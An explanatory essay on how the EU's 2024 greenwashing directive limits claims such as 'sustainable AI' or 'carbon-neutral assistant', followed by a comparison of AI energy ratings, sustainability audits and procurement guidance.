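In the European Union, a company that advertises to consumers can hardly ever call an AI tool "sustainable" without specifying what that means. The main obstacle is *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), whose rules have applied since 27 September 2026. It covers green advertising for every kind of product, including software, but doesn't mention AI. It also doesn't require companies to subtract a product's environmental footprint from its benefits.

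Three out of four products on the EU market carry a green claim, and more than half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded, according to *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the environmental organisation EEB.

The directive adds several practices to a blacklist in the EU's older law on unfair selling. A company that uses a blacklisted practice breaks the law even if nobody can show that it influenced a customer. Authorities judge other claims case by case, asking whether the advertisement would probably lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise would not have bought. They can use their own judgement to decide this, without a survey. Either way, the company must be able to produce evidence for its factual claims.

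The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains how its officials read the rules. Their answers are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Which advertisements the rules cover

The directive protects consumers, not business customers. A hospital that buys a scan reader or a farm that buys a crop sprayer has to rely on other law, such as the EU's directive on misleading advertising between businesses. Member states may extend the consumer rules to business buyers.

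Annual sustainability reports also normally fall outside the rules, because companies often have to publish them and write them for investors. The rules do apply when a company copies a figure from its report into an advertisement. For example, they would cover Google's claim about the emissions avoided through its solar mapping service if Google used the claim to attract European homeowners. The rules don't restrict researchers' use of "sustainable AI" in academic papers, because those papers aren't written to sell anything.

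An EU directive also needs national laws to put it into effect. The lawyer Sandrin-Deforge reports that the Commission sent formal notices to 20 member states on 28 May 2026 for missing the deadline. In the meantime, the older law still prohibited false or deceptive green claims in those countries.

### "Sustainable AI"

Suppose the home page of a consumer chatbot carries the words "sustainable AI" and nothing else about the environment. Under the directive, an environmental claim is any voluntary commercial message which states or implies that a product has a positive or zero impact on the environment, does less damage to it than other products, or has improved its impact over time. The claim is generic if the company makes it in words and doesn't specify it clearly and prominently in the same place, such as the same web page or television spot. The chatbot's slogan is therefore a generic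 environmental claim, even if the company explains it on page 60 of a separate report.

Generic claims are on the blacklist unless the company can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" that is relevant to the claim. It can do this in three ways:

- the product meets the criteria of the EU Ecolabel;
- it meets those of an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel of the same strict type, such as Germany's Blue Angel;
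- it reaches the top grade for some characteristic under another EU law, such as class A on the energy label.

All three depend on criteria written for that kind of product. The European Commission gives examples of what holders of the EU Ecolabel may claim for mattresses, lubricants, holiday accommodation and several other product groups, none of them software. A class A grade for a computer screen would not justify calling a chatbot shown on it sustainable.

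Even if a chatbot had an ecolabel, a company could not safely call it "sustainable". Under Recital 10 of the directive's preamble, companies should not call a product "conscious", "sustainable" or "responsible" based only on its environmental performance, because these words also cover social characteristics. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not prohibit anything. However, the binding text requires the performance to be relevant to the claim, and a court could easily hold that an ecolabel is relevant only to the environmental part of "sustainable".

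The directive's examples of social characteristics include wages and safety along the whole value chain, human rights and equal treatment. For an AI tool, these would cover the people who label training data and mine metals. But the directive has no category of recognised excellent social performance, so a company has no official way to prove the social half of a sustainability claim. In practice, it would do better to choose a word other than "sustainable".

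On this point the law is closer to Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel than to Falk and van Wynsberghe. The former want the unqualified word kept for tools that do well both environmentally and socially, while the latter's top label covers only environmental goals. The law differs from both in that a product can earn an ecolabel by doing less damage than similar products, without serving any sustainability goal. The directive therefore has no equivalent of the two-part test. This suits tools with no environmental purpose, such as translation programs.

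"Responsible AI" is a harder case because AI companies commonly use the phrase to mean fairness and safety. It might count as an environmental claim beside a photograph of a rainforest, but probably not beside a chart of error rates. Pictures and colours can't make a generic claim on their own, but they can when combined with words.

The same reasoning applies to names, so a company could not avoid the rules by calling its chatbot "EcoChat", even if it had registered the name as a trade mark. If the name would lead an average consumer to expect an environmental benefit, the company has to specify the benefit or meet the test for generic claims. The word "green" does not automatically create that expectation. For example, a developer with the surname Green might be allowed to name an assistant after himself, depending on how he presented it.

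### "Runs on 100% renewable electricity"

This advertisement is specific, so the ban on generic claims doesn't apply. The European Union gives almost the same example in the preamble, a statement that all the energy used to make some packaging came from renewable sources. The advertisement's claim must still be true of everything it appears to cover. The blacklist also bans companies from making an environmental claim about a whole product, or their whole business, when the claim concerns only one part. One example in the preamble is a firm that gives the impression of using only renewable energy while several of its sites still burn fossil fuels.

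The chatbot might answer questions in a data centre with wind power contracts, while its developer trained the model in another that drew on a gas-heavy grid. Whether the advertisement is lawful may then depend on what people understand by "runs". The word could refer only to answering questions, but a customer could just as reasonably think that it covers everything the company does to provide the service, including using rented computers at busy times.

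The larger uncertainty is what counts as using renewable electricity. Alphabet's 100 per cent figure, for example, comes from matching its renewable purchases to its consumption worldwide over a full year. The directive has no rule on whether such matching justifies the claim, or on certificates from old dams, so a court would have to decide what an average consumer understands by the claim. A consumer who had never heard of yearly matching would probably picture wind and solar power reaching the data centre, so a company that relies on matching would be wise to mention it in the advertisement itself.

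### "Carbon-neutral assistant"

Of the four advertisements, this one is the least likely to be legal. Without an explanation it is a generic claim, and the usual explanation, carbon offsetting, weakens the company's case further. Suppose the assistant causes 5,000 tonnes of emissions a year, and the company pays for forest projects that should absorb the same amount. The blacklist prohibits a company from claiming, on the basis of offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions, however good the forest projects are. The European Union's reason is that paying for a reduction elsewhere is not equivalent to a reduction in the product's own life cycle, and that customers may come to think that using the product does no harm.

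A company may still legally call a product climate neutral if the claim is based on the product's actual life-cycle impact. The Commission's officials mention certain plant-based products, which can store more carbon dioxide than their production releases. A chatbot doesn't store carbon dioxide, and making its chips causes emissions even if every data centre runs on wind power.

The company might instead point to emissions that its users avoid, for example by following advice on setting their boilers. The directive does not mention avoided emissions, but the argument would still be weak, for the same reason that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol excludes such savings from a company's inventory.

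The rule has a gap, though, because it applies to products and, according to the European Commission, not to offset claims about a whole company. "We are a carbon-neutral company" therefore isn't covered by this ban, although it must still comply with the others, including the one on generic claims. The distinction makes little sense for a firm whose only product is a chatbot, since its customers would hardly notice the difference.

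To make a claim about the future, such as that an assistant will be "carbon neutral by 2030", a company also needs a published, realistic plan with measurable targets and a budget. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the results.

### "Helps farms use less herbicide"

This advertisement could be legal if the company can show a saving against a fair baseline, because it names a particular benefit and doesn't suggest that the tool is good for the environment in general. BASF's results from Brazil are the right kind of evidence for Brazilian fields, but an advertisement in Denmark would need results from crops and weeds similar to those found there. The company would not have to publish the sprayer's electricity use, because the claim is about herbicide.

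The consumer rules would seldom apply to the crop sprayer, because its most likely buyers are farmers, who buy it for their business. The directive becomes relevant if a large AI company shows the sprayer in a television advertisement for its chatbot. Viewers would then be consumers, and they might credit the chatbot, or the whole company, with a benefit that comes from a separate and much smaller model. The advertisement could therefore break the rule against presenting one activity as if it represented the whole business. Joshi objected to the same mistake when he separated older kinds of AI from chatbots.

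The wordings in the table, with invented figures, would give the company a better chance in each case.

| Original | Safer wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Sustainable AI" | "Uses 40% less electricity per answer than our 2025 version" | Measurements of both versions on similar questions, with the same boundary |
| "Runs on 100% renewable electricity" | "Each year we buy as much renewable electricity as we use to train and run this assistant" | Meter readings from every data centre involved, and contracts for the same year |
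| "Carbon-neutral assistant" | "Last year we gave €50,000 to forest projects. This does not cancel the assistant's emissions" | Proof of payment and a fair description of the projects |
| "Helps farms use less herbicide" | "In trials on 40 farms, our sprayer used 30% less herbicide than ordinary spraying" | Results from all 40 farms, including those that saved little |

Shortening the claim in the top row to "our footprint is shrinking" would be risky, because the company's total electricity use may be rising.

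### Putting a badge on the product

Instead of a slogan, the company might display a green badge with the words "Sustainable AI". The directive treats a voluntary quality mark that promotes a product's environmental or social characteristics as a sustainability label. The blacklist prohibits displaying such a label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme.

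Such a scheme must publish its requirements, develop them in consultation with experts and other interested parties, and accept, on fair terms, any company that meets them. It must be able to withdraw the label from companies that stop complying. A third party independent of the scheme's owner and the company using the label must monitor compliance. The Commission's officials think "public authority" means one in the EU, so a label from the American government would need a certification scheme behind it, just as a private label would.

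An AI company may own the scheme that certifies its own chatbot, as long as the scheme is open to competitors and a legally separate body does the monitoring. The owner also sets the requirements. One scheme might require a low footprint, decent pay for data workers and a proven environmental benefit, while another might require only that developers measure their electricity use. Both could meet the formal conditions, because these mostly cover who checks compliance and how, and don't specify how strict the requirements must be.

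Companies can avoid the problem with "sustainable" as a slogan by using the word on a sustainability label, where it does not count as a generic claim. The European Commission warns that labels should not become a "safe haven" for misleading claims, and authorities can still act if a label gives a false impression, most obviously when an easy standard has an impressive name. Any voluntary rating of AI tools must meet the same conditions if companies want to show it to European consumers as a mark of quality.

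### The withdrawn plan for checking claims in advance

The directive requires evidence but sets no general method for producing it. In March 2023, the Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, to fill that gap. According to WKÖ (2026), the Austrian chamber of commerce, companies would have needed a complete life-cycle analysis for certain claims, and an accredited independent body would have had to check claims before publication.

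Fortuna (2025) reported in *Commission moves to withdraw greenwashing proposal in another blow to Green Deal* that the proposal came close to adoption. On 20 June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the negotiators cancelled a meeting planned for three days later. The Commission still listed the proposal as pending that October, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*.

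The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (4 November 2026) proposes withdrawing draft laws that lack enough support from the Parliament and the member states. According to WKÖ, the Green Claims Directive is among them. WKÖ's head of retail, Rainer Trefelik, welcomed the decision, arguing that existing rules were challenging enough and that the extra ones would only have led companies to stop making claims or take products off the shelves.

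The cost is a fair concern, since Mistral AI could commission a life-cycle study from consultants but a three-person firm with a translation app probably could not. However, some of the claims that disappeared would have been impossible to support. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, describes the result as a ban on unfounded claims that leaves companies with no clear way to prove theirs are true.

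Google and Mistral AI could each advertise their published carbon figures if they described them accurately, but the figures count different things, so a consumer who compared them would learn very little about which assistant does less damage. A common method would have made such comparisons possible, but only with an agreed unit and boundary for AI.

### Enforcement, and the position in Britain

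National authorities enforce the directive, and in June 2026 they agreed on a common approach (European Commission, *Commission welcomes common understanding by national consumer protection authorities*, 2026). The rules have no transition period, which was a problem for shops that still held goods in packaging printed before September. Authorities may consider whether a seller has made reasonable efforts to comply, such as covering a claim with a sticker. A chatbot company would be unlikely to get the same leniency, because it can quickly change the claims on its website.

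Consumer groups can draw attention to particular advertisements by filing complaints. BEUC's *Switching off greenwashing* describes a complaint against the energy companies ENGIE, Eni Plenitude, Shell and TotalEnergies. A similar complaint about an AI assistant could lead a court to settle some open questions, such as whether a company can claim "100% renewable" if its renewable energy purchases match its electricity use only over a whole year.

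In the United Kingdom, environmental claims must also be truthful, and companies must be able to support them. According to VATupdate (2026), the main British rules are the competition authority's Green Claims Code and a 2024 consumer protection act, and the advertising regulators oversee claims separately. A British company that markets its assistant to consumers in the EU must also follow EU rules. If it uses one website for all its customers, it may find it simplest to drop the term "sustainable AI" everywhere.

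## What do existing ratings and audits of AI tools show?

A company that wants outside support for a green claim can use several ratings and audits, from a star rating for electricity use to an audit with more than 200 interview questions. Most cover only the first half of the two-part test, limiting harm, and the audit that covers both halves does not award a label.

### Stars for electricity

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, publishes the *AI Energy Score*, the nearest thing AI has to the energy label on a fridge. This leaderboard gives models one to five stars for the electricity they use. It covers ten tasks, including writing text, transcribing speech and recognising objects in pictures. For each task, the testers drew 1,000 queries from three public datasets. They run every model through these queries ten times, one query at a time, on the same kind of Nvidia chip.

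These conditions make the comparison fair, but the score doesn't measure the full footprint. It counts only the electricity used by the AI chips, which made up little more than half of the total in Google's measurements of Gemini. To estimate the total, Hugging Face recommends adding the electricity used by processors, memory, networks and storage, and then cooling. Commercial services also process many queries together, which the test doesn't allow.

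By early 2025 the project had rated 166 models. Hugging Face noted that the smallest and largest versions of one speech transcription model differed sevenfold in electricity use, which is useful information for a hospital that only needs dictated notes transcribed. A round in December 2025 compared 40 open models and examined the effect of reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning took 30 times more power on average. Sasha Luccioni, one of the researchers, concluded that people should choose "the right model for the right task".

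The stars are less reliable than the measurements because Hugging Face describes the grading in two conflicting ways. It says that it divides the range between the lowest and highest electricity use into five equal bands, but also that the 20 per cent of models that use the most electricity get one star. If five models used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 watt-hours, equal bands would give four of them five stars, while a ranking would give each model a different grade.

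In practice, AI Energy Score appears to grade models by dividing the range between the lowest and highest energy figures into equal bands. The grades of five entries from its December 2025 leaderboard all fit this method, with each band about 2,450 watt-hours wide.

| Model | Watt-hours per 1,000 queries | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 547 | 5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 1,479 | 5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 9,462 | 2 |
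| gemma-3-4b-pt | 11,811 | 1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 12,791 | 1 |

When a rating splits the range of energy use into five equal bands, one wasteful model can raise other models' grades. Suppose the models in a class use between 5 and 30 watt-hours, and the one at 30 gets one star. If somebody then submits a model that uses 80, each band widens from 5 watt-hours to 15, and the model at 30 rises to four stars without any change to it. A company with several products could deliberately submit a wasteful one to raise the grades of the others.

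Something similar may already have happened by accident on another list, where a model tested in December 2025 has four stars at 34 watt-hours, while one tested in February 2025 has only one star at 26. Hugging Face says it recalculates old ratings at every update, about twice a year, but these two grades seem to come from separate rounds. The December round included a model that used 82 watt-hours, which would have stretched the scale.

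For text generation, Hugging Face also grades models within three size classes: up to 20 billion parameters, up to 66 billion, and larger. A very large model with five stars can therefore use far more electricity than a small model with one star. Grading by size class helps buyers who have already decided on a size, but it may mislead those who haven't, since choosing a smaller model is often the easiest way to save electricity.

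The stars also don't depend on whether the answers are right. If one model uses 1 watt-hour per attempt and is right 20 per cent of the time, it needs about 5 watt-hours for each correct answer. A model that uses 3 watt-hours per attempt and is right 90 per cent of the time needs about 3.3 watt-hours. The first would get the better rating but use more electricity, at least for users who keep trying until they get a correct answer. Hugging Face asks users to look at accuracy and speed separately.

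### Getting closed models onto the list

Hugging Face can test an open model once somebody enters its name in an online form. The developer of a closed model has to run the test itself, inside a software package that keeps the model secret, and upload the log files with a signed statement that the results are accurate. The developer also chooses the compression settings, which should match those it uses for customers, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it tested the version it sells. Consumer labels in the EU need independent monitoring, so a signed statement would probably not be enough.

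Other projects deal with closed models differently or leave them out. The University of Michigan (2026) publishes a leaderboard of open models and offers free software that companies can run on their own machines, but the software can't measure queries sent to somebody else's data centre. Version 3.0, announced in The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026), added reasoning tasks and newer Nvidia chips, so it is closer to current practice than a test on one older chip. MLPerf, an industry benchmark for speed, lets participants report electricity use but doesn't require it. EcoLogits estimates the footprint of closed models partly from rumours about their size.

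Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which also relies on estimates, gives every model the same number of tokens to process. This isolates the electricity used per token, but the results don't reflect the extra electricity a model uses if it writes three times as much as its rivals to answer the same question.

All these figures are for models, but people mostly buy products built on them. A coding agent that sends 50 requests to a five-star model can use much more electricity than a simple program that sends one request to a two-star model. The agent's maker could still truthfully advertise the model's five-star rating.

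### Carbon per unit of use

Electricity ratings don't reflect where the electricity comes from. The Green Software Foundation gives this as a reason for wanting to extend its own measure, Software Carbon Intensity, to AI.

The existing measure works much like the footprint formula, and the assessor chooses the unit, such as one user or one transaction. The version for AI is meant to cover emissions across the whole life cycle. The foundation also wants to use real-time grid data, since the same job can cause more emissions at midnight than at noon.

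The result is a rate with no pass mark, so a developer can use it to check whether this month's version is better than last month's, but it can't by itself show that a tool deserves a label. It also doesn't measure whether the tool serves a sustainability goal, which the foundation deliberately left out.

A company can still make its rate look better by choosing the unit. Suppose one chatbot's answer is 200 tokens long and causes 0.2 grams of emissions, while another's is 1,000 tokens long and causes 0.5 grams. The second chatbot causes half as much per token but two and a half times as much per answer. Buyers can compare two rates only if both companies used the same unit, and the completed task is the fairest unit for most purposes.

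### Checklists and a certificate

In 2024 Friederike Rohde and colleagues published a much broader set of criteria, the Sustainability Criteria and Indicators for AI Systems (SCAIS). According to *Impact Matters!*, it has 19 social, environmental and economic criteria, each with its own indicators and a place in the AI system's life cycle. Developers can use a related online questionnaire to get a first idea of how their system scores.

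The breadth is useful because it exposes developers who have thought only about electricity to questions about other subjects. But *Impact Matters!*, by Züger, State and Winter, points out that many of the indicators need little more than a yes or no, and that the set was made for supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. Two companies might both say yes to monitoring their energy use, even if one has meters on every server and the other makes a yearly guess. Since developers fill in the questionnaire themselves, a good result is more useful to them as a to-do list than to a customer as evidence.

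A certificate would need somebody else to check the answers. In 2020 Abhishek Gupta, Camylle Lanteigne and Sara Kingsley proposed SECure, a social and environmental certificate for AI systems modelled on LEED, an American scheme that certifies green buildings. They wanted to combine it with models that need less computing, training methods that leave data on users' own devices, and more control for people over their data.

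LEED gave architects and tenants a grade they could recognise, so the comparison with buildings has some appeal. But LEED adds up points, so apart from some compulsory items, a building can make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. Under Heilinger and colleagues' matrix, a tool may not do this. AI tools also change faster than buildings. A chatbot's certificate could be out of date within weeks if the company replaces the model behind it, and the new model might use several times as much electricity.

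### An audit based on interviews

*Impact Matters!* describes the Impact-AI method, the most thorough of these instruments. Züger, State and Winter, of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, developed it over about eight months with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, which audits companies' contribution to the public interest. They grouped indicators from earlier frameworks, including SCAIS, into interviews and tried the method on an AI project at their institute.

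The auditors come from outside the organisation and examine tools already in use. They first read whatever is public, request funding details and technical documents, and talk to independent experts in the tool's field. They then adapt the questions to the case and hold at least four interviews.

| Interview | With | Examples of what the auditors ask |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of the project | Organisational lead | What is the goal, who decides, and did anyone consider a solution without AI? |
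| Sustainability of the project | Organisational lead | Who could be harmed, how can people complain, and who pays for the project? |
| Facts about the AI system | Technical lead | What kind of model is it, how well does it perform, and where did the data come from? |
| Sustainability of the AI system | Technical lead | How much energy does it use, on what hardware, and what happens to it afterwards? |

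Together the interviews contain 218 questions on 68 topics. The auditors may also interview users, or people the tool affects. Some questions are meant to make the developers think. For example, the auditors ask them to imagine their project if natural resources, money and technical infrastructure were scarce, and ask whether AI systems built on exploitative working conditions could ever be sustainable.

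The governance interview also covers the project's theory of change, an account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the intended result. For the hospital scan reader, the theory might be that the program marks a suspicious spot, the radiologist looks again, the patient gets treatment earlier and more patients survive. Writing down these steps shows where the process could fail. If radiologists ignore the marks because too many are false alarms, the model can perform very well in tests without saving any lives. Examining the theory of change deals with the gap between information and action better than Falk and van Wynsberghe's demand that the AI system act directly.

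The auditors also ask what part the AI played in the outcome, which again raises the question of baseline and credit. An interview is a weak way to answer it, because project heads usually believe in their projects and may not know what would have happened without the software. The audit therefore depends heavily on the documents and on how strictly the auditors apply the criterion requiring convincing evidence of the results.

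After the interviews, they sort the transcripts and documents by topic and judge the project on 32 criteria. Each criterion gets one of five colours, from green for good to red for bad. The criteria cover governance (seven), transparency and participation (four), the model and data (four), social sustainability (ten), the environment (four) and the economy (three).

The method covers both parts of the two-part test. Auditors assess whether the goal has a comprehensible link to at least one dimension of sustainability, whether the project has achieved it, and whether using AI is proportionate. Four environmental criteria cover the footprint. Three are about whether efficiency, energy and materials have been "sufficiently considered", and the fourth is about whether the developers used certified hardware or considered it. None sets a limit in grams or watt-hours. Falk and van Wynsberghe's footprint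 condition also lacks a numerical limit, though with this method a sceptical auditor can at least ask follow-up questions.

Two auditors could also disagree about what counts as sufficient. Züger, State and Winter plan to describe a best and a worst case for each criterion to make judgements more uniform. They think results are already comparable because the criteria and most questions stay the same across audits. That seems right for projects with similar aims, but it is less convincing for a crop sprayer and a fact-checking program, where the same yellow rating could stand for quite different problems.

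### What the auditors have examined so far

By January 2026 the team had audited two projects. Züger told Döbereiner in the interview *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple* that both were the work of established non-governmental organisations, one fighting disinformation and the other helping people form political opinions. A third audit, on digital administration, was to follow.

HIIG's *Impact AI* names Full Fact AI as the first case study. The British charity Full Fact developed this software to help journalists and fact checkers monitor the media. It picks out claims that may be worth checking, and people decide whether they are true. The published report covers the software's strengths, possible improvements and recommendations. HIIG has since reorganised the method into seven steps and reduced the criteria from 32 to 25, so later ratings may not exactly match the scheme in the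 January paper.

The first three case studies are all about democracy. They may show whether an AI tool serves the public, but they poorly test how the method would handle a tool with an environmental purpose. Auditors of such a tool would have to judge tonnes of avoided emissions or litres of herbicide. Züger told Döbereiner that rebound effects can only be determined afterwards, in a more comprehensive evaluation. An audit of the heating controller would therefore need meter readings from homes as well as interviews with its makers.

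The participating projects are also unlikely to be typical. HIIG invites applications from organisations that publicly claim to serve society or sustainability and whose tool is due to stay in use for at least another year, and a company with something to hide won't apply. When asked whether leading AI companies would want such an audit, Züger said they tended to be moving in the opposite direction and had revised sustainability goals they had already set. At around three audits a year, the team could cover only a small fraction of the market, although other organisations may use the method, which is free.

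### Why they give no label

*Impact Matters!* says that the method provides no labels, standards or checks of legal compliance. The main reason is the paper's view that people in a democracy have to work out what is in the public interest through fair procedures, separately for each issue, and that their answer can change. The auditors therefore don't think they can verify that a project is in the public interest. They want to show how the project made its decisions, so that others can argue about them.

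This is a good reason not to certify that a tool is in the public interest. A fact-checking program might be welcome in one country and distrusted in another, and an auditor in Berlin can't settle that disagreement by awarding a label. It is a weaker reason not to certify a tool's electricity use, which can be measured without public debate. Someone could accept everything the paper says about democracy and still want a label for what can be measured.

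The five colours are also close to a label, whatever the auditors call them. The auditors chose the format to make results easy to understand outside universities, and an organisation that gets mostly green has an obvious motive to put the chart on its home page. They have avoided giving the whole project a single grade, which would let a reader skip the red squares.

### What a buyer can demand

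A large customer doesn't have to wait for a label, because it can make information a condition of the sale. In November 2026 three Canadian organisations published a guide for public bodies that buy AI, with 48 environmental practices. According to IVADO (2026), the research consortium that led the project with two partners, the practices fall into six steps:

1. define and challenge the need for AI;
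2. set up responsible governance;
3. anticipate the possible impacts;
4. write the requirements;
5. train staff in how to use the tool;
6. measure and publish its performance.

The guide comes with a chart that sorts the practices by how easy they are and how much they could reduce the impact. The guide's makers advise buyers to start with the practices that achieve the most for the least effort and add the rest gradually. For a town with one overworked purchasing officer, this advice is more realistic than Heilinger and colleagues' demand for thick sustainability.

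*Greening AI in the Public Sector* (Lipstein, 2026) sets out a similar five-step process for public agencies, from preparing the purchase to going "above and beyond". The contents page from its publisher, Data & Society (2026), gives the most space to dealing with vendors. Lipstein suggests that in some places, talking about efficiency or cost may work better than talking about the environment. That does no harm when saving money also reduces environmental impact, as when an agency picks a smaller model, but the two goals conflict when the cheapest data centre runs on coal.

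Hugging Face has drafted wording for such purchases. Vendors would have to supply an AI Energy Score or an equivalent rating, or else estimates of their electricity use and carbon emissions, along with the methods used to reduce them. After the sale, they would have to report major changes, and a false or missing disclosure could count as a breach of contract. This is stronger than a label because a buyer can claim money back. Other parts are weaker, since vendors need only make "commercially reasonable efforts" to improve efficiency. They also get priority if they can "demonstrate a commitment" to using less energy, and a well-written policy document might be enough to do that.

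A hospital could get more useful information than either provides by giving two vendors the same 1,000 old scans and comparing the electricity each program uses, the tumours it finds and the false alarms it raises. The results would apply to the hospital's own work, and vendors would struggle to prepare a special version for the test.

### Would people choose differently?

Hugging Face hopes that users will prefer models with good ratings and so put pressure on developers. How much electricity this could save depends on who chooses the model. Suppose a model uses 10 watt-hours per task and a rival uses 1. If a label persuades one user in ten to switch, total electricity use falls by 9 per cent. If the software company behind a popular app switches for all its users, who may not notice the change, the electricity used for the app's tasks falls by 90 per cent.

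Most chatbot users don't pick a model from a leaderboard, so the label probably matters more to programmers and purchasing departments. A fair experiment would show the star ratings to a random half of them and record which model they chose. It would also have to track how much they used it afterwards, because people who pick a five-star model may feel free to use it more.

### One verdict or several figures?

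Each instrument tells a buyer something different, and each leaves a company some room to look better than it is.

| Instrument | What a buyer learns | How a company could game it | What it asks of a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Electricity for one task, compared with other models | Test a leaner version than it sells | Very little for an open model; for a closed one, a costly chip and 10,000 queries per task |
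| Software Carbon Intensity | Emissions per chosen unit | Pick a flattering unit | Data on electricity, hardware and the grid |
| SCAIS questionnaire | What the developer says it does | Answer yes on the strength of weak practices | Time to fill it in |
| Impact-AI method | Ratings on many criteria, with reasons | Put forward its most admirable project | Long interviews and a lot of documents |
| Buyer's own questions | Whatever the buyer asked | Promise vague efforts | New answers for every customer |

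A single overall score would be quicker for buyers to read, but someone would have to decide how much each part counts. In an invented example, two AI tools that read scans are marked out of ten. The first gets 9 for electricity and 3 for the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, while the second gets 6 and 7. With equal weights, the second wins by 6.5 to 6. If electricity counts double, the first wins by 7 to 6.3. The choice of weights therefore determines which tool wins, and a company that helps to run the scheme will know which weights favour its own product.

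Separate figures avoid this, but they make it easier to hide a bad result among good ones. They also suit large firms, which have staff to produce them. A three-person company that sells a translation app usually rents its model from a bigger company and can't measure how much electricity the model uses, so it can only pass on what the supplier discloses. Making the small firm commission an audit would tell buyers little, because it doesn't have access to the missing figures. It would make more sense to get them from the supplier once, for all its customers.

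Hugging Face's own label is a workable mix of stars, watt-hours and test details (the task, date and type of chip), with a link to the full list. A new model can stretch the star scale, but it doesn't change the watt-hours of models already tested, so a buyer who reads both the stars and the watt-hours is much harder to mislead.
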